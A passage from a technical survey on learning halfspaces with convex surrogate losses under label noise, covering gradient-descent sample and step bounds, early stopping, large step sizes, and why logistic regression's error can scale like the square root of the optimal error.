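Gradient descent on a fixed sample needs n of order V²/ε² in this analysis. Frei and colleagues improve this to V²/ε with online stochastic gradient descent, for which n = T. The norm of its weights has no a priori bound, so the loss on the next example could be arbitrarily large. They therefore track the squared slope ℓ′(z)², which is at most L² and, by smoothness, at most 4Hℓ(z). A misclassified input has a squared slope of at least ℓ′(0)², so a small average squared slope implies a small error.

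The faster rate guarantees only that some iterate of the run, which it doesn't identify, has error at most a constant times F(v) + ε. For the logistic loss, the constants in the proof give 40·F(v), compared with 1.44·F(v) in the argument for the slower rate. In the worked example, the faster rate reduces the sample size from 700 million to about seven million, but the bound exceeds 1 when F(v) is above 0.025 (own calculation).

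For inputs with unbounded norm, Frei and colleagues also use online stochastic gradient descent, with a step size proportional to ε. The number of steps is then of order L²V²·E[‖x‖²]/ε². For isotropic inputs E[‖x‖²] = d, so the number of steps depends on the dimension even though the final error bound does not.

For the hinge loss, Ben-David and colleagues give an estimate with a much smaller constant in front of the comparator's risk. In expectation over the sample, the error of the trained halfspace is at most

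2(1 + 1/γ)ν + O(1/(γ²n)).

The argument uses a smooth loss that lies between the zero-one loss and the hinge loss. For smooth losses, the sampling error shrinks with the risk and is of order √(F·V²/n) + V²/n, up to logarithms. The square root is at most F plus a constant times V²/n, which gives the factor 2. With γ = 0.1 and a target of 0.05 for the sampling term, n is about 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithms (own calculation).

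In this estimate ν has to be the margin error. The paper defines it here as the smallest zero-one error of weights of length at most 1/γ, which equals OPT because length does not affect the zero-one error. With that definition, the four-point example contradicts the estimate. For ν = 0.001, M = 0.0005 and weights of length at most 1, the hinge minimiser has error 99.9%, while the estimate would guarantee 0.4% on a large sample (own calculation).

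Ben-David and colleagues use the estimate to argue that the hinge loss keeps its worst-case advantage over the squared loss when the sample is finite. In high dimension, the sampling error of the squared loss is also of order 1/(γ²n), and its mismatch is of order ν/γ², compared with ν/γ for the hinge loss. In low dimension, the squared loss can have a much smaller sampling error, and they leave the comparison open.

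Ji and colleagues fix the length in advance. They run projected gradient descent on the logistic loss in a ball of radius V = 1/√ε, which also avoids the gap in the proof above. To bring the surrogate risk within ε_ℓ of the best multiple of u in the ball, they need n of order V²/ε_ℓ² and T of order V²/ε_ℓ, the same dependence as before. They choose ε_ℓ according to the guarantee they want:

| Guarantee for bounded inputs | ε_ℓ | Examples | Steps |
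|---|---|---|---|
| Angle to the best halfspace O(√(OPT + ε)) | ε^(1/2) | ε^(−2) | ε^(−3/2) |
| Error O(OPT + ε), if the density varies smoothly with direction | ε^(3/2) | ε^(−4) | ε^(−5/2) |

With ε = OPT = 0.01 and ignoring constants, the weaker guarantee requires about 10⁴ examples and 10³ steps, and the stronger one requires about 10⁸ examples and 10⁵ steps. Frei and colleagues' bounds for the weaker guarantee are of the same order when their ε equals √OPT (own calculation). For sub-exponential inputs, both counts increase by a factor of d and some logarithmic factors.

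### Tails and separable data

On separable data OPT is zero, and some halfspace classifies every input correctly with margin γ. The comparator then needs length V = ℓ⁻¹(ε)/γ to bring F(v) down to ε, which is of order log(1/ε)/γ for a tail like e^(−z) and ε^(−1/q)/γ for one like 1/z^q. Inserting these lengths in the bounds above, Frei and colleagues obtain the numbers of examples and steps in the middle columns, up to logarithms:

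| Tail | Examples for error ε | Steps for error ε | Surrogate risk after T steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−z) | 1/(γ²ε²) | 1/(γ²ε) | (log²T/γ²)·(1/T + 1/n) |
| 1/z^q | 1/(γ²ε^(2+2/q)) | 1/(γ²ε^(1+2/q)) | (γ²T)^(−q/(q+2))·(1 + T/n) |

At q = 1 and ε = 0.01, the heavier tail multiplies both the sample size and the number of steps by 10,000. Frei and colleagues suspected that this gap might come from their analysis, and left matching lower bounds as an open problem.

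The last column comes from *Tight Risk Bounds for Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Schliserman and Koren, 2023), which proves upper and lower bounds of this form for smooth losses. The surrogate risk depends on the tail as the column describes, so the gap in that risk is real. With T = n, Schliserman and Koren's upper bound also needs fewer examples than Frei and colleagues' by a factor of 1/ε. *Multiclass Loss Geometry Matters for Generalization of Gradient Descent in Separable Classification* (2025) extends the bound for polynomial tails to k classes, with the same powers of T and n and an extra factor that depends on k.

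But Frei and colleagues asked about classification error, and that question is only partly answered. In one of the lower-bound examples, yx = (1, 0) with probability 1 − p and yx = (−½, 3γ) with probability p. The common input increases the first coordinate of w, which lowers the margin on the rare input. Only the second coordinate can correct this, and it grows per step by at most 3γη times the rare input's share of the sample. If the loss has a heavy tail, its slope at the common input stays noticeable long after w classifies that input correctly, so the first coordinate grows like a power of T instead of log T, and the rare input stays misclassified for longer.

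Schliserman and Koren's proof implies an expected classification error of at least a constant times ℓ⁻¹(8a)/(γ²ηT) here, where a solves ηγ²T = [ℓ⁻¹(a)]²/a. For a 1/z^q tail, reaching error e therefore takes at least on the order of e^(−(q+2)/(q+1))/(γ²η) steps. The gradient gives a matching upper bound on the training error. Each step increases u·w by at least ηγ|ℓ′(0)| times the current training error, and u·w_T is at most the length of w_T, which Schliserman and Koren bound by 4ℓ⁻¹(a)/γ. Some iterate therefore reaches training error e within the same order of steps. The heavier tail slows training, but at q = 1 the power of 1/e is 1.5, compared with 3 in Frei and colleagues' bound (own calculation).

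The number of examples needed is still an open question. In the lower-bound example for n, a pattern with probability 1/n is missing from the sample and the trained halfspace misclassifies it, which adds an error of order 1/n whatever the tail. The surrogate risk is much larger only because the loss in the example grows quadratically on misclassified inputs. Schliserman and Koren also leave open whether a Lipschitz loss would improve their bounds.

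Because of the factor 1 + T/n, the surrogate risk eventually rises with training even though the data are separable. With γ = 0.1, a million examples and all constants equal to one, the bound reaches 1 after about 10⁸ steps for a 1/z tail and about e^100 steps for an exponential one (own calculation). The zero-one error need not rise with the surrogate risk. For the logistic loss, the weights grow without limit while their direction converges to that of the halfspace with the largest margin, so the few remaining mistakes incur a larger loss but do not increase in number.

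### Early stopping with noisy labels

If the dimension is at least n, a halfspace can usually fit every training label, including the wrong ones. F̂ then has no minimiser, and gradient descent moves towards the largest-margin halfspace on the noisy sample. Wu and colleagues study this case for Gaussian inputs whose labels follow a logistic model. Under that model the surrogate minimiser is also the best halfspace, so only the sampling and optimisation errors matter.

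They stop at the first step where F̂(w_t) falls below the empirical risk of a comparator, which they build from the k most important components of the true weight vector. The excess logistic risk is then at most of order

√(max{1, tr(Σ)·‖v_k‖²}·log²(n/δ)/n) + r_k,

where Σ is the covariance of the inputs, v_k is the comparator and r_k is the variance of the part of the true score that v_k leaves out. A larger k reduces r_k but lengthens v_k, so the comparator's length again has to balance two errors. Letting k grow slowly with n brings the excess risk to zero, and the excess error with it.

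Without early stopping, the logistic risk diverges, the predicted probabilities stay wrong, and the classification error is higher. For some of these problems, with about n log n informative dimensions, every halfspace that fits all the training labels has an excess error of at least order 1/√(log n). If the constant is one, reaching an excess error of 0.1 would take e^100 examples (own calculation), while early-stopped gradient descent needs only polynomially many. In a simulation with 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, both the logistic risk and the error on new data fell and then rose as training approached a perfect fit.

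Stopping early has much the same effect as penalising large weights. Wu and colleagues compare w_t with the minimiser of F̂(w) + ‖w‖²/(2ηt). For any convex smooth risk, the angle between the two is at most 45 degrees and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415.

*Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* studies a Gaussian mixture with flipped labels, where the logistic minimiser still points in the direction of the best halfspace. Gradient descent reaches the best possible rate there if it stops once w_t is four times as long as the standard weight vector for that halfspace. If the covariance eigenvalues fall like i^(−2a) and d is about n log n, the excess error is of order n^(−2a/(2a+1)), compared with at least 1/log n for any halfspace that fits every label. Both this stopping rule and that of Wu and colleagues depend on the unknown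 true weights, so in practice one would have to choose the stopping time on held-out data.

Interpolation is sometimes better than stopping early. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) analyses kernel gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, with a kernel in place of a halfspace. The test error is lowest either at a finite time or at a perfect fit, depending on how the kernel's weight is split between the linear part and the higher-order parts that absorb noise. A kernel at the boundary between these two regimes, trained to a perfect fit, has the lowest test error of any kernel in the family at any training time.

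With arbitrary labels, early stopping guarantees much less. Wu and colleagues note that their first risk bound still holds when the logistic model is wrong, provided the inputs have light tails, but that it then applies only to the logistic risk and not to the zero-one error. On the twenty points, the first step from the origin already gives the wrong halfspace, so stopping at that step or any later one does not help.

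### Large steps

The limit η ≤ 2/(5HB_X²) ensures that the risk falls at every step. *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Marion and Bartlett, 2025) drops this requirement for logistic regression on separable data, with a penalty on the squared length of the weights. It shows that a large step size reduces the number of steps from Õ(κ) to Õ(√κ), although the risk goes up and down along the way. Here κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the objective.

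The gain is even larger without the penalty. Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, prove that gradient descent with step size η = 1/ε reaches a loss of ε in a number of steps that grows only like a power of log(1/ε). The previous bound was about 1/√ε. The power depends on the margin and the rank of the data. For more than two classes, *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* (2026) removes the dependence on ε.

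These results speed up optimisation where OPT on the sample is zero. If no halfspace fits the sample, a large step can prevent convergence. On the twenty points with the logistic loss, gradient descent with η = 100 still converges to the minimiser at −1.20. With η = 1,000, the first five iterates are about −27, 8, −74, −30 and 7. The classifier's error therefore jumps between 90% and 10%, and the error the learner ends up with depends on when training stops (own calculation).

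## When logistic regression loses a square root and when it does not

More data and more steps bring gradient descent closer to the surrogate minimiser, but they cannot lower the minimiser's own error. The soft margin argument limits this error to order √OPT, up to logarithms, if the density near the best boundary is bounded. Ji and colleagues show that the logistic minimiser's error can be this large on a well-behaved marginal, but that it falls to order OPT for bounded inputs whose density does not change abruptly with direction.

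### A distribution in four parts

The lower bound uses a distribution Q on the plane, with a separate version for each OPT up to 1/100. The best halfspace is u = (1, 0), so its boundary is the vertical axis, and a label is correct if it equals the sign of the first coordinate x₁. Q is made up of four parts:

| Part | Inputs | Labels | Probability | At OPT = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q₁ | two small squares centred at (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) | all wrong | OPT | 0.01 |
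| Q₂ | two strips of width √OPT and length 1 along the vertical axis, to its right above the origin and to its left below | correct | 2√OPT | 0.2 |
| Q₃ | two small squares centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | correct | ⅔√OPT(1 − OPT) | 0.066 |
| Q₄ | the unit disk, uniformly | correct | the rest | 0.724 |

The noise comes from Q₁, whose inputs lie about 0.7 from the best boundary. A long weight vector in the direction of u therefore has a large loss on these inputs, which keeps the minimiser's length at order 1/√OPT.

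Q₂ causes the tilt. Its inputs lie so close to the boundary that even a long weight vector gives them small scores. For each of them, yx points up and slightly to the right, so turning w upwards raises all their scores. A mirror image of the strips across the axis would cancel this effect, but Q has none.

Q₄ spreads inputs over all directions, as a well-behaved marginal requires, and a tilted classifier makes its additional mistakes there. Q₃ has almost no influence on the minimiser. Its two squares on the horizontal axis offset the vertical stretch of Q₂'s strips, so that the variances are equal again. The coordinates are also uncorrelated, because Q₁ contributes −OPT/2 to the mean of x₁x₂ and Q₂ contributes +OPT/2. The marginal is therefore isotropic after rescaling. It is also bounded, with a density of at least 1/(2π) on the unit disk and at most 2 anywhere, so the bad result does not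 come from heavy tails or a lack of spread.

### Why the minimiser tilts

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the logistic minimiser w, of length r, is nearly aligned with u, so that the angle θ between them is at most √OPT/30. Then w cannot tilt slightly downward, because Q₁ and Q₂ both push it upward.

1. The vector (3/√OPT, 0) has a logistic risk of at most 5√OPT, so the risk of w is no higher.
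2. Every input in Q₁ has z ≤ −r/2 and hence a loss above r/2. Q₁ alone contributes more than r·OPT/2 to the risk, which gives r ≤ 10/√OPT.
3. With a weight vector this short, the logistic loss still has a noticeable slope on part of Q₂. Q₂ contributes at least √OPT/30 to the upward component of −∇F, and Q₁ adds to it. Q₃ and Q₄ can each contribute less than √OPT/60 in the opposite direction. The gradient is therefore not zero, so w is not the minimiser.

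The tilt must then exceed √OPT/30. The minimiser mislabels a fraction θ/π of Q₄, which has more than half of the total probability, and so

err(w) ≥ √OPT/(60π).

The constant 1/(60π) is about 0.005, so this bound is stronger than the trivial bound err(w) ≥ OPT only when OPT is below 2.8 × 10⁻⁵. But the minimiser also mislabels all of Q₁ unless it tilts by nearly 45 degrees or more, in which case its error on Q₄ is above 10%. The proof therefore gives err(w) ≥ OPT + √OPT/(60π) for every OPT up to 1/100 (own calculation).

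### How large the tilt is

The actual tilt is much larger than the proof guarantees. At OPT = 0.01, the logistic minimiser is about (13.4, 1.9), which is 0.14 radians or 8 degrees from u. Its error is 4.3%, compared with 0.05% in the theorem. At this point, the vertical contributions to −∇F are 0.014 from Q₂, 0.007 from Q₁ and −0.021 from Q₄. Horizontally, Q₂ and Q₄ offset Q₁'s contribution of −0.007 (own calculation).

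Gradient descent from the origin starts with an even larger tilt. On the full distribution, the first step points along E[yx], which is about (0.376, 0.107) at OPT = 0.01. This direction is 0.28 radians from u, and the resulting classifier has 7.4% error. The table compares the two errors with the theorem for smaller OPT (own calculation).

| OPT | √OPT/(60π) | Error after the first step | Error of the logistic minimiser |
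|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00053 | 0.074 | 0.043 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000053 | 0.0075 | 0.0028 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000053 | 0.00075 | 0.00027 |

Training to convergence reduces the error left by the first step by a factor of about two to three, but both errors shrink only like √OPT. As OPT goes to zero, the error approaches OPT + 0.75√OPT after the first step and OPT + 0.27√OPT at the minimiser. The usual hinge loss max(0, 1 − z) is only slightly better, with an error of about OPT + 0.23√OPT (own calculation). Ji and colleagues prove the lower bound only for the logistic loss, but the hinge loss has a similar error for the same reason. On correctly classified inputs, both losses are noticeable only within a distance of order √OPT of the boundary, and the strips of Q₂ have width of that order.

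### Radial Lipschitzness

Take any plane through the origin and write the density of the inputs' projection onto it in polar coordinates, as p(r, t) at distance r and angle t. The marginal is radially Lipschitz if there is a function κ such that

|p(r, t) − p(r, t′)| ≤ κ(r)·|t − t′|

for every plane, every distance and all pairs of angles. For inputs of length at most B_X, what enters the bound is C_κ, the integral of κ(r) from 0 to B_X. If the density depends only on the distance from the origin, as for the standard Gaussian or the uniform distribution on a disk, κ is zero. If the projected densities are λ-Lipschitz in the ordinary sense, κ(r) = λr works, and C_κ = λB_X²/2.

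Q has no such κ because its density jumps at the vertical axis, which is the best boundary and the edge of a strip of Q₂. When OPT = 0.01, the density on a circle of radius less than 1 jumps there from 0.23 to 1.23.

### Three terms for the angle

The upper bound compares the minimiser ŵ with the comparator v = Vu, where V is now the length of ŵ itself. The two vectors differ only in direction, by an angle θ. For the logistic loss ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, and this identity splits the difference in risk exactly into three terms:

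F(ŵ) − F(v) = N + A + D,

N = E[y(v − ŵ)·x; u wrong],

A = E[|ŵ·x|; u and ŵ disagree],

D = E[ℓ(|ŵ·x|)] − E[ℓ(|v·x|)].

The label noise term N is the difference between how much the wrong labels raise the risk of v and how much they raise the risk of ŵ. Since ‖v − ŵ‖ is at most Vθ, the size of N is at most B_X·V·θ·OPT. The corresponding term in the soft margin argument is V·B_X·OPT, so comparing two vectors of equal length improves the bound by a factor of θ.

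The angle term A is the loss ŵ incurs by disagreeing with u when u is right about every label. The two classifiers disagree on a pair of wedges whose probability is proportional to θ. In these wedges, |ŵ·x| is at most of order Vθ for inputs at a bounded distance from the origin, so A is quadratic in θ. For a well-behaved marginal with constants U and R, Ji and colleagues show that A ≥ cVθ², where c = 4R³/(3π²U).

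Even with perfect labels, the logistic loss is positive on correctly classified inputs near the boundary, so the density term D is negative if fewer inputs lie near the boundary of ŵ than near that of u. A tilt can then lower the overall loss. Rotating the coordinates by θ makes D an integral of the loss against p(r, t + θ) − p(r, t). Under radial Lipschitzness, the density difference is at most κ(r)θ and the loss integrates to order 1/V, so |D| ≤ 12C_κθ/V. Without this condition, one can only bound each expectation separately, which gives |D| ≤ 12U/V.

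The minimiser satisfies F(ŵ) ≤ F(v), and hence

cVθ² ≤ B_X·V·θ·OPT + |D|.

With radial Lipschitzness, dividing by Vθ gives cθ ≤ B_X·OPT + 12C_κ/V². Without that assumption, θ is at most of order OPT + 1/V. How much this difference matters depends on the length of ŵ.

A short weight vector has a high risk on a well-behaved marginal, since many inputs then have small scores. If ‖w‖ ≥ 2/R, the logistic risk is at least R/(U‖w‖) even when every label is correct. The minimiser's risk is at most √(50·U·B_X·OPT), by the integrated form of the soft margin bound. Together these give

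V ≥ R/(U·√(50·U·B_X·OPT))

when OPT is small enough. So 1/V² is at most of order OPT, and 1/V is at most of order √OPT. The angle is then of order (1 + C_κ)·OPT with radial Lipschitzness and of order √OPT without it. Since the error is at most OPT + 2Uθ, the same orders hold for the error.

The inequality also shows how accurately gradient descent must minimize the risk. If the risk of the trained vector exceeds F(v) by ε_ℓ, the right-hand side grows by ε_ℓ, which adds a term of order √(ε_ℓ/V) to the bound on the angle. At length V = 1/√ε, this term is of order ε when ε_ℓ = ε^(3/2), the value used in the stronger of the two guarantees for projected gradient descent.

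### What the condition gains

On the unit disk D is exactly zero, because the uniform density is the same in every direction. The other two terms then give sin(θ/2) ≤ (3π/2)·OPT, so the logistic minimiser has an error of at most about 4·OPT for small OPT. At OPT = 0.01 this is 0.04, compared with 0.30 from the integrated soft margin bound, and at OPT = 0.0001 it is 0.0004, compared with 0.030 (own calculation). The soft margin bound is therefore far from tight on the disk, even though no argument from the same assumptions could improve its order. The minimiser's error on Q is close to the disk's bound at OPT = 0.01, but seven times that bound at OPT = 0.0001.

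For sub-exponential inputs the noise term gains a logarithm, and the error is at most of order

(1 + C_κ)·OPT·log(1/OPT),

where C_κ now integrates κ only up to 3α₂·log(1/OPT). If the projected densities are Lipschitz, C_κ can itself grow like log²(1/OPT), for a total of OPT·log³(1/OPT). On Gaussian inputs C_κ is zero and one logarithm remains. The dimension does not appear, because the argument only uses the plane that contains u and ŵ.

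Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that no decreasing convex loss can guarantee error below order OPT·log(1/OPT) for all log-concave marginals, so the remaining logarithm is not specific to the logistic loss. For s-heavy-tailed marginals, their lower bound rises to order OPT^(1−1/s). A bound of Õ(OPT) therefore also requires light tails, however smooth the density is.

Smoothing the edges of Q alone would not remove the square root. The strips of Q₂ are √OPT wide, so a continuous density would have to rise by about 1 over an even shorter distance. C_κ would then be at least of order 1/√OPT, so (1 + C_κ)·OPT would again be of order √OPT. The condition helps when C_κ stays fixed as OPT shrinks, as it does for a fixed marginal with a smooth density (own calculation).

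Radial Lipschitzness is sufficient but not necessary. The uniform distribution on a square violates it, since the density drops to zero at the edges. But the length of a chord through the square's centre changes smoothly as the chord turns, and so does the number of inputs near it. For the square, D is therefore still of order θ/V, apart from a term that is exponentially small in V (own calculation). On Q, by contrast, turning the boundary by an angle of order √OPT moves much of Q₂ out of the region where the loss is noticeable.

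### The loss without a density term

The perceptron loss max(0, −z) also satisfies ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, so the same split applies. This loss is zero on every correctly classified input, however close to the boundary, so D is zero on every marginal. A weight vector of length V whose risk is within ε_ℓ of the comparator's then has an angle of order OPT + √(ε_ℓ/V). This holds without any condition on how the density changes with direction.

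On Q with OPT = 0.01, the unit vector with the smallest perceptron risk is 0.048 radians from u and has an error of 2.1%, half that of the logistic minimiser. For smaller OPT, its error stays at about 2.1 times OPT (own calculation).

But minimising the perceptron loss over all weight vectors does not find this direction. The zero vector minimises this loss but does not classify anything. Since F(cw) = c·F(w) for c > 0, a short enough vector in any direction also has close to the minimum risk. The term √(ε_ℓ/V) in the bound on the angle grows without limit as V shrinks.

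Requiring ‖w‖ ≥ 1 would exclude short vectors, but it would make the feasible set nonconvex. Ji and colleagues therefore first run logistic regression, which gives a direction within order √OPT of u. In a second phase, they use that direction to replace the length requirement with a convex constraint. The usual hinge loss is positive at w = 0, so it needs no such constraint. But this also makes it positive on correctly classified inputs near the boundary, so its density term does not vanish.

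### Guarantees from single-index models

Other work gives guarantees for logistic regression with arbitrary labels and no condition on the density near the boundary. It compares the trained predictor with the best single-index model, a predictor of the form σ(w·x) for an increasing function σ. Logistic regression uses the sigmoid σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and σ(w·x) is the predicted probability of the label +1.

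Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Agnostically Learning Single-Index Models using Omnipredictors*, measure absolute error: the probability of a mistake if one draws the label at random with the predicted probability. Let opt_σ be the smallest absolute error of any sigmoid predictor with weights of length at most B, for some B ≥ 1. If the inputs have exponential tails, every predictor whose logistic risk is within ε of the best such weight vector has absolute error at most

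C·B·opt_σ·log(1/opt_σ) + ε

for a universal constant C. This looks like the Õ(OPT) bound, and it would apply to Q, but opt_σ is not OPT. A sigmoid with weights of length B is undecided on inputs within about 1/B of its boundary. On a well-behaved marginal these have probability of order 1/B, so opt_σ is at least of that order. The product B·opt_σ is then at least a constant for every B, and the theorem says nothing about small errors (own calculation).

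The result is useful when there is a hard margin γ̄. Weights of length log(1/OPT)/γ̄ then make opt_σ at most 2·OPT, so the bound becomes OPT·log²(1/OPT)/γ̄ up to a constant, which is larger than the soft margin bound by one logarithmic factor (own calculation). Gollakota and colleagues point out that halfspaces are the limit of sigmoids as the weights grow, and that the factor B prevents a direct comparison with the lower bound of Diakonikolas and colleagues.

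Omniprediction requires more than a small logistic risk. An omnipredictor is a single probability forecast that, once converted into a score by a fixed rule for each loss, competes with the best linear predictor under every loss in a family. The family here consists of matching losses. The matching loss for an increasing function σ has slope σ(t) − y at score t, where y is the label, 0 or 1. The sigmoid gives the logistic loss, and a linear σ gives the squared loss.

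Hu, Tian and Yang (2024), in *Omnipredicting Single-Index Models with Multi-Index Models*, construct such a forecast by combining about ε⁻² single-index models, using about ε⁻⁴ examples for any bounded marginal. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves that one model is enough, at least on the full distribution, but gives no general efficient algorithm for finding it. Cutting off that model's predictions at probability ½ gives a halfspace, possibly with a threshold.

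However, the zero-one loss is not a matching loss. Letting σ jump from 0 to 1 at zero gives the perceptron loss, for which the best score is zero whatever the forecast. The constant σ = ½ does lead to a statement about mistakes. Its loss is proportional to −y·t with labels ±1, so the best score is the largest allowed one with the sign of the more probable label. For an exact omnipredictor this gives

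err ≤ ½(1 − ‖E[yx]‖/B_X).

On the unit disk with perfect labels, ‖E[yx]‖ is 0.42, so the bound is 29% although OPT is zero (own calculation).

*How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) explains where such a bound comes from. At the logistic minimiser, the difference between the label and the predicted probability is uncorrelated with every coordinate of x. This property is called multiaccuracy. If some function in the class has correlation α with the labels, multiaccuracy alone guarantees only a correlation of 2α − 1 after thresholding the predicted probability at ½. Even with perfect labels, the best linear function on the disk has α = 0.42, so 2α − 1 is negative and the guarantee is useless. If the predictions are also calibrated, meaning that a fraction q of the inputs with predicted probability q have the label +1, the guarantee rises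 to α, which again gives the 29% error (own calculation).

The guarantee is relative to linear functions because the errors are uncorrelated with those functions. Competing with halfspaces would require the errors to be uncorrelated with halfspaces too. An algorithm would then have to find a halfspace correlated with the remaining errors, and Hu and colleagues note that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for arbitrary marginals under standard complexity assumptions. Recalibrating a trained logistic model does not help on Q either. It changes the probability assigned to each value of ŵ·x but not the direction ŵ, and because Q is symmetric, the probability still crosses ½ at ŵ·x = 0 (own calculation).

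### Inputs on the hypercube

The uniform distribution on the hypercube {−1, +1}^d has no density, so neither well-behavedness nor radial Lipschitzness applies. For the halfspace sign(x₁ + x₂), half of all inputs lie on the boundary, so the soft margin bound is useless.

*A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) still uses convex losses, but only after separating the few heavy coordinates, which have large weights, from the light ones. If the light coordinates have weights of similar size, their weighted sum behaves like Gaussian noise. Given the heavy coordinates, the label then approximately follows a single-index model with a known σ, and minimising a matching loss recovers the heavy weights. The weighted sum of the light coordinates is also spread out enough for a hinge-type loss to find their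 weights. If a few coordinates determine the halfspace almost completely, a linear program finds it instead.

The algorithm achieves error of order OPT^(1/25) + ε in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. Earlier algorithms whose error bounds also contained a power of OPT needed time exponential in a power of 1/ε. The exponent 1/25 is much smaller than the 1/2 that logistic regression achieves on well-behaved marginals. With a constant of one, the OPT term falls to 0.1 only when OPT = 10⁻²⁵ (own calculation). Chandrasekaran and colleagues say a better exponent may be possible.

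## How the kind of label noise changes the gap

On the distribution Q, wrong labels and an uneven marginal together turn the logistic minimiser away from the best halfspace. A standard Gaussian marginal has the same density in every direction, so any gap comes from the labels alone. Its size depends on whether an adversary chooses the wrong labels, they occur at random, or an adversary can only raise the probability of a flip.

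### Wrong labels far from the origin

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that minimizing a convex surrogate loss cannot guarantee error O(OPT), even on Gaussian inputs. The labels in their construction do not depend on the loss, so the same noisy distribution is a counterexample for every convex loss.

The construction uses a plane that contains the best halfspace's unit vector u. Inputs within distance Z of the origin keep their correct labels. Beyond Z, the labels follow a second halfspace roughly at right angles to the first, which flips about half of them.

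To see the effect on a weight vector w, take a circle of radius r on which the labels follow a halfspace at angle α from w. Averaged over the circle, the part of −∇F at right angles to w pushes w towards that halfspace's vector, with strength

h(‖w‖·r·sin α)/(π‖w‖), where h(t) = ℓ(−t) − ℓ(t).

Suppose w has turned by a small angle θ from u towards the second halfspace. The inner circles push w back towards u, with sin α = sin θ, while the outer circles push it further from u, with sin α close to 1. The two pushes must cancel at a minimiser.

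Convexity limits how strong the inner push can be. For every convex decreasing loss and 0 < s < c, h(s)/s is at most 2h(c)/c. If the second halfspace is exactly at right angles to the first, the pushes can only cancel when

tan θ ≥ E[‖x‖; ‖x‖ ≥ Z] / (2·E[‖x‖; ‖x‖ < Z]),

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input's projection onto the plane (own calculation). Any smaller tilt leaves a nonzero gradient, whatever the loss. The proof by Diakonikolas and colleagues has the constant 24 in place of 2.

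The numerator is roughly Z times the probability of the far inputs, which is about OPT. The tail of the marginal determines how large Z can be for a given OPT, and this gives the three lower bounds in the theorem:

- OPT·√log(1/OPT) for the Gaussian, where Z grows like √log(1/OPT);
- OPT·log(1/OPT) for some log-concave marginals, where Z grows like log(1/OPT);
- OPT^(1−1/s) for s-heavy-tailed marginals, where Z grows like OPT^(−1/s).

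With the published constants, the result is purely asymptotic. At OPT = 10⁻⁴ on Gaussian inputs, it rules out only tilts of up to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ radians, which change the label of at most about one input in 200,000, a twentieth of OPT. The minimum error it guarantees exceeds OPT only when OPT has more than a thousand zeros after the decimal point (own calculation).

The constant 2 gives useful bounds at ordinary noise levels. The table lists the error as a multiple of OPT when the second halfspace is at right angles to the first. The log-concave marginal's density falls like e^(−c‖x‖), and the heavy-tailed marginal has s = 3 (own calculation).

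| Marginal | Every convex loss, OPT = 0.01 | Logistic loss, OPT = 0.01 | Every convex loss, OPT = 0.0001 | Logistic loss, OPT = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | at least 1.8 | 2.6 | at least 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Log-concave | at least 2.1 | 3.3 | at least 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Heavy-tailed, s = 3 | at least 3.7 | 6.3 | at least 14 | 26 |

On Gaussian inputs the gap is modest and grows very slowly as OPT shrinks. It is much larger on the heavy-tailed marginal, where at OPT = 0.0001 the logistic minimiser's error is 0.26%, compared with 0.01% for the best halfspace.

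### Logistic regression on Gaussian inputs is averaging

The linear loss ℓ(z) = −z is the simplest example of the mechanism. Its surrogate risk is −w·E[yx], which has no minimum over all weight vectors. Among vectors of length at most V, the minimiser points along E[yx]. The Average algorithm and the first gradient step use the same direction, and a few wrong labels on points far from the origin can change it noticeably.

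For the logistic loss ℓ(z) − ℓ(−z) = −z, so the loss is an even function of z minus z/2. Writing e for the even function, we get

F(w) = E[e(w·x)] − ½·w·E[yx].

The labels enter only through the second term. If the input distribution is rotationally symmetric, the first term depends only on the length of w, so for any given length the risk is smallest when w points along E[yx]. On standard Gaussian inputs, the logistic minimiser therefore points exactly along E[yx], whatever the labels, and training beyond the first step changes only the length of w. The same holds for the squared loss, which is 1 + z² − 2z. It fails for the hinge loss, because ℓ(z) − ℓ(−z) is linear only between −1 and 1 (own calculation).

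The worst flips for logistic regression on Gaussian inputs are therefore the worst flips for an average. Let y* be the correct label and q a unit vector at right angles to u. The average turns towards q most if the adversary flips the labels of inputs with y*(q·x) < −t, where t is chosen so that these inputs have probability OPT. The tilt then satisfies

tan θ = e^(−t²/2)/(1 − 2·OPT).

The tilt also has an upper limit that holds for any choice of flips. Flipped labels shift the average in any direction q by at most twice the probability-weighted sum of |q·x| over the flipped inputs. This sum is largest when the flipped inputs are the two opposite tails, each with probability OPT/2. If t′ is the point where a tail of that size begins, then sin θ ≤ 2e^(−t′²/2). The table gives both figures (own calculation).

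| OPT | Tilt from the flips above | Resulting error | As a multiple of OPT | Upper limit for any flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.068 | 0.029 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00099 | 0.00042 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000012 | 0.0000049 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

For small OPT, the multiple is close to 1 + 1.13·√log(1/OPT), so logistic regression matches the order of the lower bound for Gaussian inputs. The general bound of Ji and colleagues has log(1/OPT) instead of its square root because it does not use the rotational symmetry of the Gaussian.

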